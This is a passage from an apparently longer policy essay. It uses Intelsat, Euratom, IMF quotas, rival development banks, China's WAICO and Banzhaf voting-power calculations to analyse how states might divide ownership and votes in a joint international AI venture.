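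According to Forethought, the committee took most decisions unanimously, so it is hard to tell how often the thresholds changed an outcome. The unanimity could mean either that the members agreed or that they could all predict the result of a vote.

### What the owners received

The committee set charges for using the satellites high enough to cover running costs, repay the original investment and pay a return on it. It credited the repayment and return to the owners in proportion to their quotas. If these came to $40 million in one year, a member with 8% of the quotas and 8% of the use would pay $3.2 million toward these and get $3.2 million back. If it accounted for 12% of the use, it would pay $4.8 million and get back $3.2 million, and the difference would go to members whose share of the use was smaller than their quota.

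When members' ownership matches their use, they owe each other very little and have little to quarrel over. An AI venture that sold mainly to outsiders would lose this advantage, because its profits would come from customers who owned none of it.

The owners also received telephone circuits. The committee tried to meet every member's request and took quotas into account when it allotted capacity. Companies in member states could compete for the contracts to build the satellites. If two bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, the committee was to spread the work roughly in proportion to quotas. Otherwise the better bid won, so France's 6.1% quota could help French companies only when bids were comparable, and it didn't guarantee them any income.

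Under the text in HMSO's edition, Intelsat's members and their companies could use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties, but only to design, make or use equipment for Intelsat's own network. Everything to do with rockets was excluded. A European firm could therefore learn to build parts for the common system, but it could not lawfully apply the same inventions to a separate one. These terms are narrower than the free access to all inventions that Forethought describes.

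A departing member had to pay what it owed plus a sum for contracts already signed, and the agreement did not provide for a refund of its investment. The other members absorbed its quota. The departing member could recover something only if the committee let it transfer its rights to another country.

### The 40% cap

The interim agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent terms, but these did not take effect until February 1973. Talks began in February 1969, and a compromise from Japan and Australia became the basis for the draft. The old terms stayed in force until the new ones took effect, so the delay did not disadvantage the United States.

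Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), each member's investment share equalled its percentage of actual use, subject to a small minimum. A country whose traffic grew faster than others' had to own more of the organisation, and the American share fell without further bargaining as use grew abroad. Votes were based only on the part of each share that came from international traffic and domestic traffic across the sea. Most other domestic traffic did not count, so a large country could not gain voting power simply by putting its internal telephone network on the satellites.

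No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors, which gave the smallest the largest proportional increase. Under this rule, a governor with 52%, the American share in MacAskill's plan, would give up 12 percentage points. If there were nineteen other governors, each would gain 0.63 points, which would increase a 2% vote by almost a third and a 10% vote by only 6%.

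The board passed a proposal on an important question if at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, whatever their votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop a proposal under the first rule by itself, but it needed three allies to stop one under the second, so it no longer had a veto of its own.

An assembly sat above the board, and every state had one vote in it. The assembly decided on amendments and some special uses of the satellites, but it could mostly only make recommendations on general policy. This gave small states a voice without giving them control over money that others had contributed. COMSAT also lost its position as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

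Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same kind of service. When domestic satellites, then regional systems and finally fibre-optic cables took business on the busiest routes, it had to lower its prices there, and therefore in poor countries too. Rich members were in effect paying to keep distant places connected, which the United States had once thought worthwhile as a way of winning friends during the Cold War. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, the Cold War ended soon afterwards, and the members privatised Intelsat about a decade later, in 2001. Forethought attributes the privatisation largely to developed countries' loss of interest in the system. An AI project that gave poorer states cheap access would depend on its rich members in the same way, and a voting formula would not protect it if they lost interest.

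### Euratom's separate rules

Euratom's founders came closest to Intelsat's method in their joint research budget. The original treaty fixed the contributions and the votes side by side.

| | Contribution | Votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 30% | 30 |
| West Germany | 30% | 30 |
| Italy | 23% | 23 |
| Belgium | 9.9% | 9 |
| Netherlands | 6.9% | 7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.2% | 1 |

The budget needed 67 votes. France and West Germany could pass it with only the Netherlands' support, but neither could block it alone. These weights applied only to the budget. The research programme it funded required unanimity, as did any change to the contributions. Luxembourg, which paid a five-hundredth of the contributions, could therefore veto the programme but had almost no say in the annual budget. Under the same rules, members of an AI project would decide unanimously what to train, perhaps every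 five years, and vote by weight each year on how much to spend. Small members would like this arrangement, but AI changes a lot in five years.

Shares in the Euratom Supply Agency, which oversees trade in nuclear fuel, carry hardly any rights. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision establishing Statutes for the Euratom Supply Agency* (2008), as amended in 2013, sets the capital at €5.856 million. Germany, France and Italy each subscribe €672,000, or 11.5%, and the statutes list the same share for the United Kingdom, which has since left. A member pays a tenth of its subscription when it joins, unless the Council calls for more. It earns no dividend or interest, and it can recover what it paid only if the Agency closes.

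Subscribing capital also doesn't give member states control of the Agency. The European Commission appoints the head of the Agency and can veto the Agency's decisions. Member states nominate the members of an advisory committee, whose seats reflect experience in the nuclear industry as well as capital. Croatia has two seats, the same as Belgium, which subscribes six times as much. When consulting the committee is compulsory, the head can still act against its opinion after waiting ten working days.

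The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Agency first claim on nuclear materials produced in member states and the exclusive right to sign contracts for their supply. If the Agency cannot fill all orders, it divides the available supply in proportion to the orders, regardless of who subscribed the capital. Users may buy directly from abroad if the Agency cannot deliver in reasonable time or can do so only at excessive prices. An AI venture short of computing power could similarly ration queries in proportion to demand, although members would soon learn to order more than they needed.

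Euratom's inventions are open to more uses than Intelsat's were. Any member state, person or company able to make effective use of a Euratom patent can demand a licence for a suitable payment, and the Court of Justice sets the terms if the two sides can't agree.

The treaty also lets states and companies set up joint undertakings for particular projects, without prescribing who owns them. The Commission proposes how to finance the project, and the Council, which represents the member governments, decides by a weighted majority. The Council must be unanimous if Euratom is to pay or if an outside state is to take part. Each undertaking has its own statutes and otherwise follows ordinary commercial rules, often with tax advantages. This arrangement would suit states that agreed on common safety rules for AI but wanted to own different laboratories, more than it would suit states that wanted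 a single laboratory.

### Who owns the uranium?

Under the Euratom treaty, the Community owns all plutonium and enriched uranium that comes under its safeguards, meaning its system of inspections and accounts. But whoever lawfully holds the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the rules on safety, inspection and the Agency's first claim. An account records the value of each holder's material, and the holder keeps any gain or bears any loss when the price changes.

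The Community thus has legal title to the fuel, but a power company holds it and takes the profit and the risk. The Community doesn't own the material that states process for their armed forces, which matters most for war, because it lies outside the safeguards. Euratom's limited control comes from inspections and supply rules, which it could have had without owning any material.

### What carries over to AI

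Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share a strategic technology in which it leads, but poor evidence that a state will give up its own programme for a share, because the Europeans had no programme of their own to give up. They considered threatening to build a rival network but found that their technology was not good enough. The closest thing to compensation for holding back went to American companies. The telephone company AT&T had been planning its own global system, but Congress gave the task to COMSAT and let the carriers buy half of it and fill six of its fifteen board seats. The carriers paid for their stock, so at most the right to buy it was compensation.

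Dividing shares in an AI venture by use would appeal to a state that stopped training models, because it would need the venture's models more than before and its share would rise. But it would have to pay for the increase, as Intelsat's members did, and the largest share would go to whichever country put AI to work fastest, which might not be the most careful one. Use is also hard to measure once a member holds the weights. The venture can count queries sent to its own computers, but it can't easily count what a government runs in its own data centre.

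The rule lowered the American share in Intelsat because the rest of the world was catching up in telephone traffic. But if American companies adopted AI faster than anyone else, it would raise the American share year after year, and only the 40% cap would protect the other members. Allies who like the Intelsat model should probably push harder for the cap than for the allocation key.

Satellites were also easier to share because the members could leave out the most dangerous part. The United States kept its rockets to itself, and armed forces built their own communication satellites. Nobody has found a comparable way to separate out the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model, since a system that writes a company's software may also be able to break into another country's. This makes a narrow licence like Intelsat's more appealing to the leading state, but also harder to enforce, because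 engineers who learn to train a model take that knowledge home.

Euratom's form of ownership would give even less control over model weights than it does over uranium. An inspector can weigh fuel and notice that some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. This form of ownership suits chips better, because they can be counted and are hard to make. A venture could own the chips in its members' data centres, let the members use them, and rely on its ownership mainly to justify inspections. Ownership would not physically stop a member government from keeping the chips, since they would already be in that member's buildings.

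## Why voting shares are hard to change: the IMF quotas

Intelsat recalculated its members' shares from their traffic, so the American share fell without a vote. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has no such rule. Its members have to agree on every change in their shares, and they last agreed on a substantial one in 2010.

### What a quota decides

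A member's quota is a sum of money stated in special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's unit of account, each worth about $1.34. The IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026) lists what depends on the quota: how much a member must pay in, most of its votes, how much it may borrow, and its share of any new SDRs the Fund distributes. In 2021 the Fund distributed SDRs worth $650 billion, and the United States, with 17.4% of the quotas, received about $113 billion.

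An IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member. Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* puts Ethiopia's quota at SDR 300.7 million, or 0.06% of the total, and its votes at 4,459, or 0.09%. About 3,007 come from the quota, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. The same 1,452 make almost no difference to the United States, which has more than 800,000 votes.

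Governments have several reasons to fight over a quota because it affects borrowing and contributions as well as votes. A country that expects to borrow will defend its quota even if it cares little about votes, and a country that wants more votes has to contribute more money.

### The formula

The IMF calculates what each member's quota ought to be from four quantities: GDP (with a weight of 50%), openness (30%), variability (15%) and reserves (5%). Openness adds up a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows swing from year to year, as a sign of how badly it might need a loan. GDP is itself a mixture, as *How member countries' quotas are determined* (2012) explains, with 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing-power rates, which adjust for local prices. If *Y*, *O*, *V* and *R* are a member's shares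 of the world totals, its score is

*c* = (0.5*Y* + 0.3*O* + 0.15*V* + 0.05*R*)⁰·⁹⁵

The Fund then scales the scores so that they add up to 100%. The exponent of 0.95, known as the compression factor, helps small members. A country with 0.01% before compression ends up with about 0.013%, while the largest members lose a little.

The next table applies the formula to China, whose share of the world economy has grown, and Japan, whose share has shrunk. The figures for GDP and reserves are rounded estimates for the early 2020s. Those for openness and variability are rough guesses, so the results are approximate.

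| Per cent of world total | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, market rates | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| GDP, purchasing power | 19 | 3.5 |
| GDP, 60/40 mixture | 18.1 | 4.1 |
| Openness | 10 | 3.5 |
| Variability | 8 | 4 |
| Reserves | 25 | 9 |
| Weighted average | 14.5 | 4.2 |
| Calculated quota, after compression | about 13 | about 4 |
| Actual quota | 6.4 | 6.5 |

China has about half the quota share that the formula gives it, and Japan has about one and a half times its calculated share. The guesses matter little for China, because its GDP would give it more than 8% of the quotas even if it had no trade and no reserves. The gap between rich and poor countries as groups is smaller. In a 2015 update, the IMF calculated that emerging and developing countries should have 48.7% of the quotas, and they had about 42% once the 2010 reform took effect.

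### From the 2010 reform to the principles of 2026

In 2010 IMF members agreed to double total quotas and to shift more than six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing and underrepresented countries. China's share was to rise from about 4% to 6.4%. But the members had linked the new quotas to an amendment that reformed the executive board, and the amendment needed 85% of the votes. The United States had nearly 17%, so the amendment could not pass without it, and Congress did not approve the package until December 2015. Members could pay for their new quotas only after the amendment took effect, which the IMF dates to 26 January 2016.

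The next increase left every member's share unchanged. In December 2023, members agreed to raise every quota by 50% without the reallocation many countries had demanded, as Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* reported. The Fund acknowledged that many members would have supported a reallocation, according to Context.ph. Instead, members asked the executive board to develop possible approaches to reallocation by June 2025, including a new formula.

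The board missed that date. *IMFC Chair Statement Analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Fund, noted that members had put the work off until spring 2026 and reduced it to "a set of principles to guide future discussions". The resulting principles contain no formula or numbers. Members agreed that shares should better reflect countries' positions in the world economy and that the poorest countries should not lose share, but that no review should change any member's share excessively.

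Meanwhile, the 50% increase still needed the consent of the United States. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Fund's board gave members another six months, until 15 November, to consent. The extension also covered the 2010 increase, which a few members had apparently still not accepted. In mid-October the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking congressional approval. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reports that he also wanted any future reallocation to use a new formula.

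Members already disagree about what that formula should include. At a meeting of officials from developing countries in Bangkok, Iran's representative argued that it should not count voluntary financial contributions, according to Mehr News Agency's *تأکید ایران بر اصلاح نهادهای مالی بینالمللی و بازنگری سهمیهها*. Counting them would favour countries with money to lend.

### Why the losers can wait

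Under the Fund's articles, a change in quotas requires 85% of the votes, and no member's quota can change without its own consent. Hardly any government would consent to a cut, so in practice shares move only when the total grows and some members take more of the growth than others. If the total grows by a fraction *g*, a member that takes none of the increase sees its share fall from *a* to

*a*/(1 + *g*)

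A 50% increase in total quotas can therefore lower a country's share by at most a third. If Japan received none of the increase, its share would fall from 6.5% to 4.3%, which is still above its calculated share. China would need about a quarter of the same increase to reach 13%.

The 2023 decision therefore set the rising countries back more than it first appears. It raised quotas by a large amount without changing any shares, and the next increase may be a long way off, since Bessent says the Fund has enough resources. Rich countries have little reason to hurry, because as a group they would fall from about 58% of the quotas to 51% under the 2015 calculation. They need only a little over 15% of the votes to block a change.

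Self-interest does not fully explain why voting shares are hard to change. The 2010 reform reduced the United States' share by only about a quarter of a percentage point and left its veto intact, while Saudi Arabia and several European countries lost more. Yet the long delay came from the US Congress, which was divided over foreign spending. This suggests that the difficulty of a change depends on how many bodies must consent to it, as well as on how much any member would lose.

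### Do members choose the formula for its result?

The American Treasury designed the first quota formula to produce a ranking chosen in advance. Raymond Mikesell, then a young economist there, recalled in *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994) that his superior, Harry Dexter White, gave him the desired ranking in 1943. The United States was to come first, with Britain at about half its level, followed by the Soviet Union and China. Mikesell tried different combinations of national income, gold, trade and trade fluctuations until he found one that came close to this ranking.

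Later attempts to base quotas on principle had little success. In 2000 a panel of outside experts under the Harvard economist Richard Cooper proposed a simple formula based on GDP and variability. It would have given the largest rich countries even larger shares, and the members never adopted it. Before members agreed on the present formula in 2008, the Fund's staff spent about two years calculating the effects of alternatives. *IMF Quota and Governance Publications* (2025) lists a "Request for Additional Simulations" from 2007 and "Possible Elements of a Compromise" from 2010. A 2016 IMF statistical appendix shows what each member would receive under several formulas, so a government could check its own result before deciding which principle it favoured.

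Formulas may still have some effect. A government that calls for a share far above its calculated one has to explain why, and the formula shows which countries are underrepresented even when members won't act on it. The American share has also fallen by almost half since the 1940s, from about a third, so large changes are possible over decades. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy compared the Fund with the World Bank, which has similar members and rules, and found that voting shares at the Bank followed changes in economic power more closely. He attributes this to competition, because a dissatisfied country can find or create another development bank more easily than another lender for financial crises.

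On Lipscy's account, an AI venture would adjust its voting shares most readily while members could still credibly threaten to leave and build their own models. But the venture's purpose is to get members to stop building them, and a state that stops loses this bargaining power as its engineers' skills and its chips become outdated.

### When capability changes within months

The IMF has struggled to keep its quotas in line with economies that grow by a few per cent a year. Keeping shares in line with AI computing power would be much harder. Suppose two members begin with equal computing power. One expands it 2.5 times a year, the recent growth rate of the world's capacity, and the other 1.5 times. After one year, they hold 63 and 37 per cent of their combined computing power. After five years, roughly how long the 2010 IMF reform took to come into effect once agreed, they hold 93 and 7 per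 cent.

Although fixed shares are hard to change, a formula based on current capability could take back most of the shares a state received for agreeing to stop expanding its computing power. If a state with 20% of all computing power stopped expanding and the others grew 2.5 times a year, it would have less than 4% after two years. Fixed shares avoid this, so they are the natural choice for compensation. They give members a reason to exaggerate their capability before they sign, but not afterwards. However, a member whose power grows later can only accept the old percentages, ask others to give up shares, or leave.

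**Automatic recalculation** solves the problem of consent if the charter makes the new shares the default. At the IMF, the old shares continue unless 85% of the votes support new ones, whereas the European Central Bank's shares are automatically recalculated from statistics every five years. An AI charter could bring recalculated shares into force unless a large supermajority objected, and could let a member's votes fall without any payment or act of parliament.

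But members would then try to increase whatever the rule counted. If two members each had a million chips and split $100 billion of annual profit in proportion to their chips, one could buy another 100,000 and raise its share from 50% to 52.4%. At $30,000 a chip, this would cost $3 billion and bring in $2.4 billion a year, so it would pay for itself in about fifteen months. The other member would have the same incentive, so the venture's profits would fund the race it was supposed to restrain. Population and GDP are harder to manipulate, but a formula using only these would miss most of the changes in AI.

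Adjusting shares gradually could help. If each recalculation closed a quarter of the gap between a member's present share and its target, four annual rounds would close 68% of it. Members would then gain little by manipulating any single year's recalculation. However, those losing shares would have years to organise against the rule, so the charter would need to make the rule as hard to repeal as the shares are to change.

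**An expiry date** forces a decision by ending the old terms unless members agree on new ones. Its effect depends on who would suffer most if the talks failed. A member with a strong national laboratory could hold out, so each government would want to rebuild its own as the date approached. Expiry would also be dangerous if it ended inspections or left nobody with authority over the model weights. It would be wiser to let only the voting rights expire, perhaps replacing them with temporary equal votes among the founders, and to keep the limits on training in force. The leading state would dislike equal votes, so it might negotiate seriously to avoid them, but it might also refuse to sign the original agreement. Members would also feel little pressure to agree if they could postpone the date, as the Fund's board has done with its deadlines for consent.

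**A renegotiation clause** requires less, since members only have to talk. The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years, but its articles call for an adjustment only if the members think it appropriate, and the review that ended in 2020 produced no increase. A rising member would use such talks to ask for more, while an overrepresented one could prolong them. MacAskill's plan would expose the allies to the same delay, unless American dominance declined as it did in Intelsat.

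A venture could make any of these clauses easier to accept by paying the members that lose influence. In a report published by Boston University, Maia Colodenco, Florencia Asef Horno and Marina Zucker-Marques consider ways to compensate countries whose IMF quotas shrink. An AI venture might do this by separating dividends from votes. A state whose votes fell from 20% to 10% could keep 20% of the profit, including any part it had been granted for stopping its own programme. Members that gained votes might accept this if they valued control more than money. The arrangement would work only if the venture made a profit, and a government that feared what the models could do might still refuse to give up votes for money.

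## When dissatisfied states found rival institutions

A member that can't get more votes may take its money elsewhere. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, study coalitions that are unhappy with one international institution and use another to challenge its rules. Some move to an existing body, and others found a new one. Many stay in the old institution but give it less support.

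This account starts with a coalition that has tried and failed to change an institution from within. If the coalition has no outside option, meaning an alternative that would serve its interests, nothing changes. If it has one, the outcome depends on whether the other members believe the coalition would use it. When they do, and nobody with a veto objects, the institution normally adjusts and the coalition doesn't need a rival. A rival becomes likely when the others doubt the threat, or when they believe it but someone blocks the concession. On this account, most rival institutions result from failed threats, while successful threats are harder to find because they left no new institution behind.

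Morse and Keohane don't claim to explain why some coalitions have good alternatives and others don't. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) extends his argument about competition between lenders to fields such as collective security and internet governance. He argues that members can credibly threaten to leave only where they have attractive alternatives. A competitor to the IMF, for example, would need a great deal of money at short notice and access to sensitive information. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy explains that it would also need a broad membership to provide political cover. In the early 1980s Japan threatened to withhold money from both the IMF and the World Bank unless it got more influence, and it succeeded much sooner at the World Bank.

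A threat to leave is weak when there is no rival institution to turn to, even if the member pays a lot. The United States withdrew from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, after failing to win a larger say for the biggest contributors. Lipscy dates serious reform at UNESCO to 1999, about fifteen years after the withdrawal.

An invented example shows why the cost of a rival matters so much. Suppose each member's present share is worth 10. A rival would be worth 20 to each of its founders and would cost 60, which they would split equally. With *n* founders, each would gain

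20 − 60/*n*

States therefore benefit from leaving only if at least seven leave together. If the cost falls to 15, two are enough. At the original cost, ten founders would each end up with 14, so the old institution would have to raise the value of their shares from 10 to 14 to keep them.

### Rival satellites

Intelsat faced one rival that failed to attract customers and several that succeeded. The Soviet Union and eight other socialist states signed the agreement for Intersputnik in November 1971. Each had one vote and paid in proportion to its use of the system. This gave small states a much larger say than Intelsat's weighted votes did. But a telephone network is valuable mainly for the people it reaches, and few of the world's international calls went to or from Intersputnik's founders. Forethought describes Intersputnik as tiny compared with Intelsat.

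Intersputnik, the Soviet bloc's rival to Intelsat, was probably not the reason Intelsat capped American votes at 40%. Negotiators agreed on Intelsat's permanent terms in May 1971, six months before the Soviet bloc signed the Intersputnik agreement. Moscow had announced its plan in 1968, so the prospect of a competitor might have helped a little to secure the cap, but the Americans had already promised to renegotiate.

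The Europeans had a more serious alternative by then. France and West Germany were building an experimental satellite called Symphonie, and the United States would launch it only if they didn't use it commercially. This condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. At the Intelsat talks, the United States also wanted to keep the ban on regional systems. The final text still referred to a single global system but gave members a procedure for setting up separate ones.

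By the 1980s, a group of states could buy satellites instead of developing the technology themselves. Arabsat, which belongs to the members of the Arab League, bought its first satellites from a French manufacturer and launched one on an Ariane rocket in 1985. Europe's system, Eutelsat, divided ownership and votes largely by use, much as Intelsat did. France and Britain began with about a sixth each. Eutelsat is now a listed company, and the French state is its largest shareholder, with just under 30%.

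Intelsat responded to these competitors by cutting prices, and it made no further large concession on votes. Because ownership followed use, a member that moved part of its business elsewhere, for example by sending calls through Eutelsat, ended up with a smaller share of Intelsat.

### Two banks and a crisis fund

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, while the US Congress was still holding up the IMF reform that would raise China's share. The United States urged its allies to stay out of the new bank, but Britain applied in March 2015 and other large European countries soon followed. The bank had 57 founding member states, but the United States and Japan did not join.

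China subscribed just under $30 billion to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, or 30.3% of the capital that the founders took up. It received only 26.1% of the votes, because the charter divides 12% of all votes equally among members and gives each founder 600 extra votes. But amending the charter, raising the capital or choosing the president requires three quarters of the votes, cast by at least two thirds of the members, so China can block any of these decisions alone. China had objected to the similar veto that the United States holds over quota changes at the IMF.

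Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed in July 2014 to found the New Development Bank with equal shares and equal votes, although China's economy was larger than the other four combined. The most important decisions need the consent of four of the five founders as well as two thirds of the votes, so no single founder can veto them. Later members cannot hold more than 7% of the votes each, and the founders must keep at least 55% between them.

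| | Largest founding share | Main voting rule | Size by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersputnik | payments followed use | one vote per member | about two dozen members |
| AIIB | China, 30.3% | weighted votes; three quarters for major decisions | about 110 members; more than $60 billion in approved financing |
| New Development Bank | five founders, 20% each | votes follow shares; four founders must agree to major decisions | 11 members; about $40 billion in approved loans |

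Equal shares limit a joint AI project to what the member least able to pay can afford. Each founder of the New Development Bank subscribed $10 billion but had to pay in only $2 billion, spread over several years, which South Africa could afford. If the same five states split Leicht's $500 billion frontier project equally, each would owe $100 billion, roughly a quarter of South Africa's annual GDP. They would have to build something much smaller or give up equal shares.

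Founding a rival bank did not free its members from the system they were unhappy with, either. The New Development Bank borrows on international markets, and in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it stopped new lending in Russia. Russia held a fifth of the founding votes but could not prevent this.

The strongest evidence for Lipscy's theory comes from a second agreement that the five states signed on the same day as the bank's. In it, they promised each other up to $100 billion in emergency loans as an alternative to the IMF. But the crisis fund still depends on the IMF, because a member can borrow only 30% of its allowance unless it also has an IMF programme. No member is known to have borrowed anything. The development bank, which the same states founded over the same grievance, became a working lender.

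### Did the older banks give way?

The timing suggests that the AIIB put some pressure on the IMF. In March 2015 the American treasury secretary, Jack Lew, warned Congress that its delay was making other countries doubt the American commitment to the Fund. Congress approved the reform that December, a week before the AIIB's charter took effect. But members had agreed to those changes five years earlier, and there has been no shift of that size since.

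The World Bank conceded more. Its 2018 capital increase was designed to raise China's voting weight in its main lending arm from about 4.5% to 5.7%. Even this increase is hard to attribute to the new banks, because a 2010 agreement, made before either bank existed, had raised China's weight by a similar amount, from 2.8% to 4.4%. Neither increase brought China's voting weight close to its share of the world economy.

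The Asian Development Bank does not fit Lipscy's argument well. It lends for the same kinds of project in the same region as the AIIB, so competition should have affected it most. Yet China still has only about 5% of its votes, less than half of Japan's share. One possible explanation is that the AIIB puts little pressure on the Asian Development Bank, because the two often finance projects together and there are more good projects than either could pay for.

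These cases support a weaker version of the theory than I expected. Cheap rivals give dissatisfied states an alternative, but the old institution may respond by lowering its prices, slightly changing the distribution of votes, or doing nothing.

### What it would cost to leave an AI venture

Whether an AI venture resembles a development bank or the IMF depends partly on which cost estimate is right. The AIIB's founders had to pay in about $20 billion of its capital, roughly what the *Blueprint* expects the leading computing cluster to cost in 2028. A coalition that could found such a bank could therefore afford that cluster, though not necessarily the next one. Leicht's project would cost 25 times as much as the 2028 cluster. A bank also gets most of its money back when borrowers repay, whereas a frontier model loses much of its value as soon as a better one appears.

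The departing states would also have to buy chips, and the United States controls the export of the best ones. In the satellite case, Ariane first flew six years after Europe approved it. A country could fall behind in AI development long before a new chip industry produced comparable chips.

Open-weight models make leaving easier, but mainly for states that want to use AI rather than build it. A member that objects to the venture's prices, or to its limits on what the member's hospitals may do with a model, can switch to a downloaded model that is some months behind, and the venture would probably have to lower its price, as Intelsat did. Switching gives no more influence to a member that wants a say in what the venture trains next.

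Open models may also stop being a good alternative once the venture succeeds. They are close to the frontier because independent companies keep training and releasing them. A treaty like MAGIC's would end that supply unless the venture released its own models. Five years after signing, a state that had relied on open models could find that its best alternative was still a model from around the time it signed.

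Know-how would spread more easily because engineers would take it home, so members with many staff in the venture would need less time to start a rival project. A founding member that wants to keep its bargaining power should probably care more about staff posts than about an extra percentage point of equity. But its engineers will have little to work with if its chips are in a shared data centre abroad.

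### Which states could credibly leave?

The United States could leave most easily, since its companies already build frontier models and most of the world's AI computing power is on its territory. Its partners would therefore worry about an American departure at least as much as the United States would worry about theirs. China could also continue alone, with far less computing power but its own laboratories and a growing chip industry.

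No other single state has a comparable option. The European Union might build a frontier rival with partners such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but the middle-power ventures described earlier would take years and depend on American chips. The Gulf states have money and sites for data centres, but they need the same chips. India has many engineers but little computing power. For now, a threat by any of these to leave and build a rival would be credible only if several left together and paid in advance.

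The Netherlands and Taiwan could not replace the venture, but they could hurt the remaining members by withholding machines or chips, even if no rival appeared. They would also lose their suppliers' largest customers, so they could more easily threaten to delay deliveries than to stop them permanently.

States have a reason to exaggerate what they could do alone, and Morse and Keohane note that such claims make honest threats harder to believe. A state could prove its ability by training a powerful model and publishing the results, but this would break the agreement in a venture meant to stop such training. A charter could offer departing members a less dangerous alternative, such as a cash payment and a licence for an older model. That would give them some leverage in arguments about dividends without giving them the newest weights, though it would hardly satisfy China or the United States.

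### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an international body for AI, but it does not build models. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. None of the signatories belonged to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

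Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. According to the Chinese business news service Yicai, a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so it is unclear whether the treaty itself is in force.

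A council makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Klerk.ru describes WAICO's work as exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and helping members use AI in fields such as industry and medicine. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says its purpose is cooperation and governance. Joint research could conceivably lead to a jointly built model, but these accounts mention no plan to train one, no shared computing capacity, and no equity for members.

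It is also doubtful that WAICO is a rival institution as Morse and Keohane define one, with rules that conflict with or significantly modify those of an existing body. SESEC presents it as a counterpart for developing countries to the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the United Nations, while Klerk.ru says WAICO treats the United Nations as the central forum. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The article adds that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips.

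So far WAICO's members appear to have gained a forum and some training. At the conference that accompanied the signing, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at the organization's first summit called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries. China could meet part of that request by selling or lending the services of its own companies, which would make the other members customers of Chinese laboratories rather than owners.

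## Vetoes and supermajorities over training and deployment

A state can own part of a venture and still have no influence over it. Suppose states A, B and C hold 52%, 30% and 18% of the votes, and proposals pass by simple majority. A alone decides every proposal. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, give a similar example in which three members cast four, two and one of seven votes, and the two smaller members have no power even though they hold three sevenths of the votes.

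### Measuring power

The Banzhaf index takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* in 1965. To compute it, list every coalition, meaning every group of members that might vote yes together, and pick out those with enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. If η*ᵢ* is the number of coalitions to which member *i* is critical, its index is

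β*ᵢ* = η*ᵢ*/(η₁ + η₂ + … + η*ₙ*)

If the three states need two thirds of the votes, A and B can win together with 82%, A and C with 70%, and all three with 100%. A is critical to all three coalitions. B and C are each critical only when voting with A alone, because either can drop out of the full group without changing the result. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so A has 60% of the power and B and C have 20% each.

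| Votes needed | Power of A (52% of votes) | Power of B (30%) | Power of C (18%) | Winning combinations out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 100% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two thirds | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 |
| Three quarters | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 85% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 |

C should prefer a two-thirds rule to a three-quarters rule, although the higher threshold seems more protective. With an 85% threshold, all three states have equal power, but only because each can block any proposal. If each state voted by tossing a coin, a proposal would pass one time in eight.

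The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic for allies, and it ignores who writes the proposals. It is most useful for finding members whose votes can never change the outcome.

### The IMF's 85% rule

The United States can veto changes to IMF quotas, which require 85% of the votes. It has about 16.5%, so the other members together fall about 1.5 percentage points short.

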